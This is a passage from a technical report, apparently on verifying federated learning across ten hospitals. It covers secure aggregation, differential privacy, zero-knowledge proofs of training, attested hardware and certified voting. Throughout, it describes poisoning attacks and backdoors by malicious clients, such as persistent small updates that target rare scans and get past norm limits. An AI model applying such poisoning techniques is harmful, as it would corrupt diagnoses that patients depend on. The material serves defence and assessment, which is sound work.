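The 98 looks suspicious only because the masks in this example are small. Real protocols draw masks from a huge range and make numbers wrap around, as a clock does after 12. Every masked number is then equally likely, whatever the update. C's 98 could be an update of 1 with masks that add up to 97, and the excess could equally be in A's 11 or B's 2.

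The masks cause a problem when a client drops out. If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the server gets a total of 13, although A's and B's updates add up to 11. The extra 2 comes from the masks they share with C, which no longer cancel out. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard solution in 2017. Before the round, each client splits the secret behind its masks into *shares* and gives one to every other client. A large enough group can rebuild the secret from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing. When C drops out, A and B send the server their shares of C's secret, and the server works out C's masks and subtracts the 2.

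But if C was only slow, and its −1 arrived after the server had rebuilt C's masks, the server could calculate C's update. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each client therefore adds a private mask and distributes shares of that too. According to *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), the server collects shares of the pairwise masks for clients that dropped out and shares of the private mask for clients that finished. Honest clients never release shares of both kinds of mask for the same client.

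Later work has mostly tried to reduce the overhead of secure aggregation. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to use a single setup instead of exchanging secrets in every round, since the overhead of those exchanges grows with the number of clients. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), clients send recovery messages one after another until the server has enough, so the overhead depends on how many clients drop out rather than on a worst case fixed in advance.

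### Whom the masks protect against

The sum can reveal an update if enough clients work together. A and B know their own updates, so if they also learn the sum, they can calculate C's as 12 − 4 − 7 = 1. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*. A smaller group can still subtract its own updates and make better guesses about the rest. Phones have more protection because each update is combined with many more others. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum number of clients in each aggregation at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application. In the ten-hospital federation, each update is combined with only nine others.

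A malicious server can also send one client a model designed to make that client's update stand out in the sum. Bell and colleagues assume that this does not happen, but note that clients can prevent it by comparing digital fingerprints of the models they received. The ten hospitals could easily make this comparison.

The claim "We use secure aggregation" is therefore too vague for an assurance case. Kotevska and colleagues propose that every privacy claim name the thing protected, the observer, the channel through which it might leak, what the observer is allowed to learn, the guarantee and the evidence. For the ten hospitals, a claim might be that the server's operator learns nothing from the masked messages about one hospital's update except what the sum reveals, as long as no more than three other hospitals help the operator. The evidence would be the protocol's proof and a review of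 the installed software. Hiding whether a hospital took part in a round needs a separate claim, because the timing of messages can reveal it even when the masks work.

### Checks that stop working

According to the European Union report, developers usually counter poisoned data by looking for statistical anomalies in the updates from individual clients. Secure aggregation hides those updates, so the server cannot run this check or use the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or nearest-neighbour mixing. If the tenth hospital sends −51.8, as in the earlier example, the server receives only the total, −50, and can only divide it by ten, which gives −5.

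The server also can't audit a client by testing its update separately or measuring how much its training changed the model. Faults are hard to trace afterwards too. If the model began to miss tumours in round 140, an assessor with saved copies of the global model could identify the round but not which hospital caused the fault. The developers could repeat the round ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time, but only if the hospitals still had the same data and agreed to help. Comparing the ten sums with the original would also reveal every hospital's update, which would undo the privacy protection.

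Checks on the combined result still work when individual updates are hidden. The voting method of Andreina and colleagues, for example, needs only successive global models. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists other compatible defences, such as changing only the parameters with the largest combined updates, or training several models on random groups of clients and letting them vote on each prediction. These defences may limit the damage, but they don't identify which clients caused it.

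A compromise is to reveal the sums of small groups of updates and apply a robust rule to those sums, as in bucketing. But if the ten hospitals form pairs, each sum contains only two updates, so either hospital can subtract its own to find its partner's.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

Clients can prove properties of their updates without revealing them. In one method, each client sends a *commitment*, which hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. Some kinds of commitment let the server combine the hidden numbers and reveal only their total. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a public rule, such as the limit on length used in norm bounding.

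Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) built such a system, RoFL, at ETH Zurich. A client can prove that the length of its update (the L2 norm) or the size of its largest entry (the L∞ norm) is within a limit. The server also checks that the masks cancel, because a client could otherwise corrupt the sum with inconsistent masks.

EIFFeL can enforce any rule that developers can write as additions and multiplications on a single update and public values. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares, and the other clients check them under the server's supervision. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested limits on an update's length and rules that compare an update with one calculated from public data. EIFFeL can't run Krum, which compares clients' updates with each other.

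Like RoFL, ACORN proves that updates are within a size limit, but it compresses the commitments so that clients send much less data. The ACORN-detect version stops the round when it finds cheating, while ACORN-robust identifies the cheating clients and leaves out their updates.

The table uses Bell and colleagues' comparison of how much data each client sends or receives, with 1,000 clients, 5% of them malicious, and a model of about 262,000 parameters. Without any protection, each client would transfer 0.7 MB.

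| System | What a client proves | Attackers the check allows for | If a check fails | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Length or largest entry is under a limit | Malicious clients, but the server follows the protocol | The round may have to restart | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | Any rule about a single update | Under a third of clients malicious, server honest about the check | The update is left out | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
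| ACORN-detect | Size is under a limit | Malicious clients | The round stops | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | Size is under a limit | A limited share of malicious clients, and the server follows the protocol | The update is left out | 1.35 MB |

The comparison comes from ACORN's designers, and nobody has run EIFFeL at this scale. EIFFeL's data requirement grows with the square of the number of clients, so the 240 GB figure is a poor guide to what a few hospitals would need. If the same scaling holds for ten clients, each would need only tens of megabytes per round. EIFFeL may therefore suit a few institutions, although with ten hospitals its guarantee covers at most two malicious ones.

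Computing time is another drawback. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, when updates are compressed to 1,000 numbers. For a photograph classifier with 273,000 parameters, they compressed the updates to 10,000 numbers, and each round took 20.5 seconds and accuracy fell by about 7%. Bell and colleagues report under 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop for an ACORN-detect client with 250,000 parameters.

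In RoFL, a client with a fast machine took 157 seconds to prove that an update of 262,000 parameters was within a length limit, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. With ten hospitals and 200 rounds, the total would be roughly 20 hours if the server checked the proofs one at a time. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so an image model with 25 million would take nearly 80 days. More processors would shorten this, but developers who cite a small-model benchmark still need to show that the method is practical for their own model.

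Lycklama and colleagues limit the size of every entry in an update, but save time by checking only a random sample. They accept a one in 100 million chance of missing an attack that pushes at least 0.5% of the entries over the limit, which requires checking about 3,700 of the 262,000 entries. A sample of this size would miss a single entry over the limit almost 99% of the time. They acknowledge this gap but argue that an attack exploiting it would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, criticising a different system that also samples entries, object that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. An assessor should prefer checking every entry if that is fast enough for the hospitals.

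Newer systems mainly improve reliability. *Armadillo* has the same purpose as ACORN-robust and ensures that the server always obtains the sum of the valid updates. It needs a constant number of message exchanges, whereas ACORN-robust needs more as the number of clients grows. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025) applies input checks to the private collection of statistics, which hospitals could use to report label counts.

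None of these proofs shows that a client trained honestly. A hospital can invent an update of the permitted length or train on mislabelled scans and still produce a valid proof. Proving the entire local training run is a separate, harder problem. A rule can also exclude honest clients. EIFFeL guarantees that every honest client is included, but it defines honest clients as those whose updates pass the check. If the rule compares updates with one calculated from public scans of adults, the children's hospital may fail the check, and the guarantee would then not cover it.

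Commitments could also help restore the lost audit trail. Each hospital could keep its update and the key to its commitment, and agree by contract to disclose both to an independent assessor after a serious fault. The assessor could then confirm that the disclosed update was the one the hospital had used. Updates would stay private in ordinary rounds, but the audit would work only if the hospitals kept the files.

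### Small steps over many rounds

A size limit restricts what a client can do in one round, but the effects can accumulate. If ten hospitals have equal weight and no update may be longer than 1, one hospital can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. If it pushes in the same direction for 200 rounds, it can move the model by up to 20.

The model moves that far only if the other hospitals' updates don't counteract the change, and for a rare kind of scan those hospitals may have no data that would. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one attacker in every round and a limit on update length of 1.5 times the median. A backdoor on common images succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training, while one on rare images reached 50% success after 75 rounds for handwritten digits and 500 rounds for photographs.

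The limit did stop attempts by one client to plant a backdoor in a single round, even on rare images. Lycklama and colleagues consider such single-round attacks the greater danger for phones, since an attacker would need to control over 1% of all phones to be selected consistently. The ten hospitals take part in every round, so any malicious hospital can attack continuously. For them, a size limit helps against accidents and crude attacks but gives little protection against a persistent attacker who targets rare patients.

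### Limiting influence with noise

*Differential privacy* can limit a client's influence over the whole of training. In each round, the clients or the server clip every update to a fixed length, and the system adds random noise to the sum. The amount of noise determines how strong the guarantee is. At the level of a client, the training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two federations that differ in one client and any set S of possible models,

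P(model in S) ≤ e^ε × P′(model in S) + δ

Here P is the probability with one federation and P′ the probability with the other. A small ε means that adding or removing a client hardly changes the result. Developers usually describe this as a privacy guarantee, because an observer can't tell from the model whether a given client took part. The same guarantee also limits sabotage. Let S be the set of models that misread scans of a certain implant, and suppose training without the malicious hospital would produce such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, adding that hospital can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 3 the limit is about 20%, and with ε = 5 there is no useful limit.

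If three malicious hospitals work together, ε is effectively three times as large. The guarantee fails if a malicious client can skip the clipping. When secure aggregation hides the updates, the server needs proof that each one is within the clipping bound before it can rely on differential privacy to limit sabotage.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of clients. Suppose a model has one parameter, a clipping limit of 1, and a single release of the result with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. Under a standard formula, the noise added to the sum must have a standard deviation of about 4.8. In the average, the standard deviation is then about 0.48 with ten hospitals and about 0.0007 with 6,500 phones.

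| Who would move the parameter by 0.5 | Change in the average | Typical noise, ten hospitals | Typical noise, 6,500 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.0007 |
| One client in ten | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.0007 |

With ten hospitals, the noise is about as large as a change that appears in all ten updates, and almost ten times as large as one that appears in only one. If only one hospital treats patients with a rare implant, the model will probably not learn to read their scans. More training rounds don't solve this, because each additional release of the model weakens the privacy guarantee, and every round then needs more noise to compensate.

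The phones do much better, because even a group that makes up a tenth of them stands out from the noise. But a group of six phones among the 6,500 would move the average by less than 0.0005, so rare groups lose most there too. Lycklama and colleagues describe the underlying problem, which is that a model has to memorise unusual examples to handle unusual cases, and an attacker uses the same ability to plant a rare backdoor. Noise that prevents the backdoor therefore also prevents the memorisation the model needs. Developers who add noise should report accuracy for each hospital and each rare group, with and without the noise.

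Hospitals can instead protect individual patients, which needs less noise because one scan in 1,000 has little effect on a hospital's update. This limits the influence of any one scan, but not that of a hospital that has mislabelled all its scans. Kotevska and colleagues warn against extending a guarantee for single records to a whole institution, because the resulting limit is too weak to be useful.

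### When privacy and robustness compete

If the hospitals don't trust the server, each can add noise to its update before sending it, enough to protect its patients' privacy. The server still receives separate updates and can apply a robust rule to them. But the noise makes honest updates vary more, so a bad update is harder to distinguish from them.

Suppose each hospital sends an average over 1,000 scans, and each scan's contribution has length at most 1. Protecting one scan with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, for a single release, requires noise of about 0.01 in each parameter. In a model with a million parameters, this noise has a total length of nearly 10, while the update has length at most 1. Without noise, the robustness guarantee described earlier (κ = 0.84 for the trimmed mean with one bad hospital in ten) keeps the result within 0.92 of the honest hospitals' average. With noise, this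 limit rises to about 8.4, and the noise also shifts the honest average by about 3.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that this conflict extends beyond the trimmed mean. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), they derived a lower limit on the error of any algorithm that both protects honest clients' data with differential privacy and withstands a given share of malicious clients. The limit rises as the privacy guarantee gets stronger or the share of malicious clients grows, and falls as each client holds more data. They also designed an algorithm whose error essentially matches the limit.

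The aggregation rule considers every possible group of honest clients and chooses the one whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. It compares ten groups when one of ten hospitals is bad, but when ten of 1,000 clients are bad there are more than 10²³ groups, far too many to check.

The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the privacy guarantee covers single records, not whole clients. It also requires each honest client's data to be protected from everyone else, including the server. The lower limit is derived from the simple task of estimating an average. It describes the worst case, so a particular federation may do better.

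The easiest assumption for hospitals to change is whether they trust the server. With secure aggregation, nobody sees a hospital's update alone, so each hospital can add only a share of the noise, but the server can't apply a robust rule to the separate updates. If the hospitals instead let a trusted operator read the updates, the server can compare them before anyone adds noise. Protected hardware might provide some of that trust without giving the operator access to the updates.

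If ten hospitals have contracts with one another, letting the server's operator read their updates may give more assurance than hiding them. The hospitals would need to restrict who can open the updates and how long the operator keeps them, and to accept the risk that someone reconstructs a patient's scan. An assessor should ask for a written decision on whether to hide the updates, because it determines whether anyone can trace a fault to the hospital responsible.

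## How a client can prove that it trained as agreed

To show that it trained as agreed, the hospital has to prove that its update results from running the agreed program on a particular dataset, starting from the current global model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this *verifiable training* and includes the agreed settings, such as the step size, in the claim to be proved. A proof that the update is within a size limit doesn't show that the hospital trained at all.

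Each part of the claim prevents a form of cheating. If the claim left out the starting model, a hospital could resend an update from an earlier round, and if it left out the dataset, the hospital could train on different images each time. The claim should also cover the program's random choices, such as the order of the scans, because a hospital that controlled them could train a hundred times and send whichever result it liked best. The hospitals can prevent this by deriving every random choice from a number that they generate together in each round.

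A hospital can commit to its dataset without revealing it by publishing the *root* of a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, it computes a digital fingerprint of each scan and its label, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one, the root, is left. Changing a single label changes the root. With 1,000 scans, the hospital can later show that one of them was in the dataset by revealing that scan, its label and ten fingerprints, one for each level of pairing, while keeping the other 999 scans private.

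| Method | What the hospital supplies | What the checker does | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitment to the data, update and proof | Runs a short verification program | The cryptography and the encoding of the training program |
| Attested hardware | Update and signed records of inputs, code and outputs | Checks the signatures and compares fingerprints | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack |
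| Repetition | Saved models, settings and access to the data | Reruns some or all of the training | That small numerical differences are innocent |

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The hospital first has to rewrite its training as a long list of equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how. Additions and multiplications become equations directly. Some other functions are awkward to express as equations, so the hospital proves that every input-output pair it used for them appears in a public table. It also commits to the intermediate values of the calculation and proves that they satisfy all the equations.

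Checking the equations one by one would take at least as long as repeating the training. A method called *sumcheck* avoids this. Suppose a hospital has committed to four hidden numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It treats them as the values of one formula at the four corners of a square, where x and y are each 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

The hospital adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1, which gives 8 + x, and sends that expression. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17. The checker then picks a random x, say 4, where the expression equals 12. The hospital replies with the formula for x = 4, which is −1 + 14y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −1 and 13, add up to 12 as they should. The checker then picks a random y, say 3, where this formula equals 41, and asks the hospital to open its commitment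 at the single point (4, 3). The committed formula also gives 41 there, so the checker accepts the total.

If the hospital had claimed 18, it would have needed to send a false expression, such as 8 + 2x. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random x would almost certainly leave the hospital with another false claim, which the final opening would expose. Real systems draw x and y from a very large range of numbers and hide the partial sums that this example reveals. Doubling the length of the list adds only one exchange, so a list of a million numbers needs about 20 exchanges. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of this kind, and such products make up most of a neural network's computation.

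Sumcheck saves the checker much work, but the hospital still has to process every number. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per training step. Each step took 15 minutes to prove. Each new proof also covers the earlier steps, so the final proof stays at 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps there are.

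At that speed, each of the ten hospitals would need 25 hours to prove the 100 steps it takes per round. Two hundred rounds would take about seven months, even with all the hospitals working at the same time, and their batches of 50 scans would probably make it longer. Checking all 2,000 proofs would take less than five minutes.

Proving is reportedly much faster in other systems. A notice from IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, describes zkDL, whose developers claim that it can prove each training step of a network with 200 million parameters in less than a minute, with a proof under 20 kB. Differences in hardware, batch size and security level make such figures hard to compare.

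Recent work has concentrated on fine-tuning language models. Xia and colleagues list VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. It can handle such large models because it covers *low-rank adaptation*, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. The proof still takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step, and each step in these tests used only one example. Proving a hundred steps on the largest model would take about seven hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system with a lower reported time of 17 to 31 seconds per step and verification in under 200 milliseconds, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is unclear from these figures whether it is faster than VeriLoRA.

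A complete proof is therefore plausible for a short fine-tuning run that can finish overnight. Training a diagnostic model from scratch over hundreds of rounds would need proofs many times faster than those of Abbaszadeh and colleagues.

### Proving less than the whole run

The hospital can save time by proving only some of its training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that select these steps at random. The hospital has to commit to its model after every step, before it learns which steps the checker has chosen. Otherwise, it could repair those steps afterwards.

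If a hospital faked 10 of its 100 steps, a check of 25 random steps would catch it 95% of the time, but if it faked only one, the check would miss it 75% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching free riders, who save effort only by skipping most of the work. But a malicious hospital needs just one fake step, because it can train honestly for 99 steps and then replace the result with any update it likes.

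A client can instead prove a property of the model it trained. In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), each client proves that its updated model reaches an agreed loss on the dataset it has committed to. The proof also ties the client's weight in the average to the size of that dataset. This stops a client with 100 examples from claiming 9,100, as in the toy example of federated averaging, unless it adds invented examples to the dataset. Each proof took 80 seconds to produce and 0.9 seconds to check, but it covered only four images of handwritten digits, so these times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove the loss on 1,000 scans.

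George and colleagues also simulated 100 clients, 20 of which sent, in two of the rounds, a model that always answered "0". Rejecting updates that failed the loss test raised the final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%. They ran this simulation without producing the proofs, chose the threshold through repeated experiments and did not compare the loss test with robust aggregation. The attack was also crude, and a subtler one could pass the test. For example, a backdoor that affects only a few rare scans would hardly change the loss on a hospital's own data.

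In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have each client prove how similar its model is to a benchmark trained by the server on clean data of the server's own. The server then accepts only the models that score best. The other clients don't have to upload their models, but the method has the same bias against unusual clients as the server-side tests described earlier. It also assumes that clients train honestly.

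A proof can instead cover only the steps that differential privacy depends on. A system called VeriDP lets a client prove that it clipped each example's contribution and added the declared noise. Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. At that speed, a hospital that trains on 1,000 scans five times per round would need between half an hour and 12 hours to produce each round's proofs.

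For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished model's test score and leaves out the training. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test examples, then proves the model's score on them without revealing its parameters. On texts of 512 tokens, proving the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Because the trainer commits first, it cannot fit the model to the test, which is an advantage over scores that hospitals calculate on scans they have selected. But the auditor learns only about the chosen examples, and a model trained on the wrong data could still score well on them.

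### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment can cover all of local training much faster. When the training program starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing an *attestation*. If a hospital has installed the wrong version, its fingerprint doesn't match the agreed one.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in using ordinary attestation for this purpose. Attestation describes the program when it starts, but not which data the program later reads or which update it produces. It also depends on keeping keys secret from the machine's owner, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory through *side channels*, indirect clues such as the time an operation takes. A hospital that extracted the key to its attested connection could send an invented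 update that appeared to come from the approved program.

In ExclaveFL, the hardware signs a separate record for every task. For example, the record of hospital 3's training in round 12 contains fingerprints of the global model it received, its dataset, the training program and the resulting update. The record of the server's averaging contains fingerprints of all the input updates and the resulting model. An auditor links the records by matching each output to the next task's input. If hospital 3 swaps its dataset in round 50, the dataset's fingerprint changes. If the server leaves out the hospital's update, or anyone withholds a record, an expected link is missing.

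The design assumes that the machine's owner may be able to read everything in the protected area. Only the signing key has to stay secret, and it sits in a separate security processor. This suits a hospital, which is allowed to see its own scans. In Google's newer system for phones, by contrast, the server's hardware decrypts other people's data, so a side channel could expose that data even if the program ran correctly. Anyone who could read the server's memory in ExclaveFL would likewise see the hospitals' updates, unless the hospitals also used secure aggregation.

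In tests by Guo and colleagues with up to four clients and six models, training slowed by less than 12%. For a language model with 124 million parameters, the whole job took 3.3 hours instead of 3.0. In a test with artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage. This overhead is small enough for ten hospitals, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of training can take a thousand times as long as the training itself.

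The tested version is less secure than the full design. Guo and colleagues couldn't change the firmware of the AMD processors they used, so they replaced the security processor with software that runs on the main processor and shares memory caches with programs an attacker may control. The full design needs the manufacturer's cooperation. It also isn't meant to stop advanced physical attacks, such as extracting the signing key from the chip. A hospital has physical access to its own machines, so an assessor has to judge whether anyone there would have the skill and motive for such an attack. The researchers ran their tests on rented cloud machines, which are harder for a hospital to tamper with, but using them would mean moving the scans out of the hospital.

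Each record also proves only that the program produced the stated output at least once. A hospital could run the training many times and show the auditor a single run, so the random choices still need to be fixed in advance, even with attested hardware.

### Repeating the computation

An assessor can check training without cryptography or special hardware by repeating part of it. In *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate models along with the settings and the order of the data. The checker loads a saved model, repeats the steps that followed and compares the result with the next saved model. In the ten-hospital federation, an assessor could start from the global model of a randomly chosen round, repeat a hospital's 100 steps and compare the result with the update the hospital sent. Because the scans can't leave the hospital, the assessor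 would have to do this on site, using a computer that the hospital doesn't control.

The two results will often differ slightly even if everyone was honest, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a processor keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Different chips group additions differently, and a parallel chip may group them differently from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences can grow.

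Comparing fingerprints doesn't work here, because a change in the last digit of one parameter changes the entire fingerprint. The checker has to accept any result within a certain tolerance, which a dishonest hospital can exploit. If honest repetitions differ by up to 0.01 and the checker accepts 0.02, the hospital can shift every update by 0.01. With a weight of one tenth, it could move the global model by up to 0.2 over 200 rounds. That is a hundredth of what the previous section's size limit of 1 would allow, so even an imperfect repetition can restrict a client far more than norm bounding does. But the gain depends on how closely honest runs agree, and the assessor should measure that agreement on the actual hardware before setting the tolerance.

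Proof-of-learning is less secure when the trainer chooses the settings. A forger could claim to have used tiny steps and save so many intermediate models that each falls within the tolerance of the one before, without having trained any of them. Guo and colleagues think the versions of the method that need less computation can be subverted. Papernot, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote a 2023 critique, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which is cited in *OVIG* (2026), a paper presenting a newer way to check training. The ten hospitals agree on the starting model, the step size and the number of steps, which removes much of the forger's freedom but doesn't prove the method secure.

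If the software forces every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order, honest results match exactly and the checker needs no tolerance. Exact matching also allows a *dispute protocol*, in which several computers do the same job and a referee steps in only if their results differ. The referee asks two that disagree for fingerprints of their models from halfway through training. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. Repeating this finds the first disputed step among 100 in no more than seven comparisons, and the referee then recomputes only that step.

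Such protocols suit open projects that train language models over the internet on strangers' computers. The training text can be public, so anyone can repeat a job, and the referee needs little computing power. Xia and colleagues note that only one of the computers has to be honest. If one attacker owns them all, they can all return the same false result and no dispute arises.

A hospital's training is harder to repeat in this way, because the second computer also needs the scans. If the hospital owned both computers, the check would not be independent. The assessor could install one inside the hospital, but it would be simpler to rerun a few random rounds there.

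### Checking the server's sum

Even if every hospital trains correctly, the server can leave out an update or change the weights. If the hospitals can see one another's updates, they need no special proof, because any of them can recompute the weighted average. With ten updates of 10 million parameters each, this takes a laptop seconds at most.

Clients can check the server's total without anyone learning the individual updates if they use commitments that can be added together. Suppose clients A, B and C commit to updates of 4, 7 and 1. Combining the three commitments gives a commitment to 12, which the server can open if it also has the sum of the clients' keys. If the server announced 13, the opening would fail.

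PoCoFL handles more general rules by having the server prove that it applied the agreed one. In the basic version, with five clients and a small digit-recognition model, the proof took 121 seconds to produce and 1.4 seconds to check. That version publishes the updates, so recomputing the average would be easier. In an encrypted version, each client spent 2.5 seconds preparing its update and evidence, and the aggregators spent 31 seconds combining and decrypting the updates. An independent check took 7 seconds. Decryption required all three helpers, so the lead server couldn't decrypt an individual update alone.

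These proofs show that the server used every update in its published record exactly once and with the right weight, but not that the record includes every update the hospitals sent. Each hospital should therefore check that its own update is in the record before accepting the new model. George and colleagues suggest a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, which would also make it harder for the server to show different records to different hospitals.

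### Faithful training on false data

Proofs, attested hardware and repetition all start from the dataset that the client supplies. If a hospital labels every scan that shows a certain implant as healthy and then commits to those labels, its training passes all the checks. George and colleagues state that their proofs do not show that the data is genuine or representative. Guo and colleagues likewise do not try to detect data poisoned before training begins.

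A proof of training still limits an attacker, who can no longer send an arbitrary update and has to manipulate the training data instead. But data-only attacks got past norm bounding in the edge-case experiments described earlier, so proofs of training don't replace defences against backdoors. Proofs of training also catch a free rider that sends random numbers, but not one that downloads public scans and trains on those.

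To prevent that substitution, the hospital's scanner or image archive could sign every scan when it records it. The proof would then include a check that every scan in the committed dataset has a valid signature. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also binds its training proofs to the data's origin and the rules for using it. Signatures make it much harder to invent scans or edit them later. But a doctor adds the diagnosis after the scanner has signed the image, and the doctor's signature wouldn't show that the diagnosis is correct. The hospital could also selectively leave out patients. Detecting this would require a complete list of scans from the archive, with a reason for each one the hospital didn't use.

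An assessor can also ask for proofs about the dataset as a whole. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the model's developer first commits to the data and the trained model and proves that training on that data produced that model. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data and model. For the hospitals, they might ask how many patients were under 18 or how many scans appear twice. Unlike counts that a hospital merely reports, these answers have to match the data it used for training. But the totals will still be correct if labelling mistakes cancel out. Very specific questions could also reveal something about an individual patient, so the hospitals need to agree on which questions they will answer.

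Attested hardware can show that a hospital prepared its data as agreed. In one of Guo's tests, each client ran a program to remove abusive text before training. The program took 257 seconds and added 2% to the training time. The signed record shows that the program ran on the dataset used for training, but not that it found all the abusive text.

Checking the labels requires someone to look at the scans. Before the assessor arrives, the hospital commits to its dataset by publishing the root. Without this commitment, it could show the assessor one dataset and train on another. The assessor picks 100 of the 1,000 scans at random, the hospital shows them with their fingerprints, and an independent expert reads them again. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is under 1%. Every later proof or attestation refers to the same root, so one visit covers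 the data for all 200 rounds.

A random sample is much less likely to catch a few targeted errors. If a hospital has mislabelled only five scans, all with the same rare implant, a sample of 100 will miss all five 59% of the time. The assessor should therefore have the expert read every scan in the rare groups that the hospitals listed before training, as well as the random sample. This check still fails if the expert and the hospital's doctors overlook the same kind of tumour, because they will agree on the wrong label. A biopsy or a later scan can settle such cases, but only for patients who had one.

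## What mathematical certificates guarantee about a federated model

Checks on a hospital's data and training can miss errors, so an assessor also needs to know how much one bad hospital could change the finished model's diagnoses. A mathematical certificate can provide a proven limit on that change, but only for specified kinds of attack and only if its assumptions hold.

Certificates for federated models differ in what they hold fixed and what they let vary.

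| What varies | What stays fixed | Example for the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The scan, by a small amount | The finished model | No change to this image below a certain size alters the diagnosis |
| What up to m clients send during training | The scan and the honest clients' data | The diagnosis would be the same whatever any one hospital had sent |
| The model, which the server draws at random | The scan and the distribution of models | At least 70% of the models the server might draw diagnose this scan correctly |

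A guarantee of one kind does not imply any of the others. For example, if a malicious hospital has trained the model to label every scan showing a certain implant as healthy, that wrong diagnosis may still be stable under small changes to the image.

### Voting among separate models

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits a client's influence by restricting how many models it can affect. The server divides the clients into groups, and each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning. The models then vote on every input, so a client in only one group can corrupt only one vote.

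Suppose the ten hospitals form five pairs, and four of the five models classify a scan as diseased. At worst, one malicious hospital takes over its pair's model and switches that vote, which leaves a 3 to 2 majority for diseased. Two malicious hospitals in different pairs could switch two votes and change the diagnosis. If they shared a pair, they would control only one vote, but the certificate has to allow for the worst case.

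In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of malicious clients that the vote can withstand is

m* = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For five models and two possible answers, a vote of 5 to 0 withstands two malicious hospitals, 4 to 1 withstands one, and 3 to 2 withstands none. Cao and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a larger number without further assumptions about how the groups train.

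The same arithmetic applies if an attack has already happened. A doctor who sees a 4 to 1 vote, and trusts that at most one hospital is malicious, knows that honest training would have given the same answer, because changing any one vote leaves the majority in place. The hospitals could display the vote with each diagnosis and send every 3 to 2 result to a second reader. This protection also covers client backdoors that no efficient test can find, because the proof relies on counting votes rather than detecting the backdoor. It does not cover backdoors inserted by the server.

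A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*. For m malicious clients, it is the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly by a margin that m clients cannot overturn. For example, the five models might give these results on 1,000 test scans:

| Vote | Scans | Malicious hospitals withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 to 0 | 700 | 2 |
| Correct, 4 to 1 | 150 | 1 |
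| Correct, 3 to 2 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong | 70 | – |

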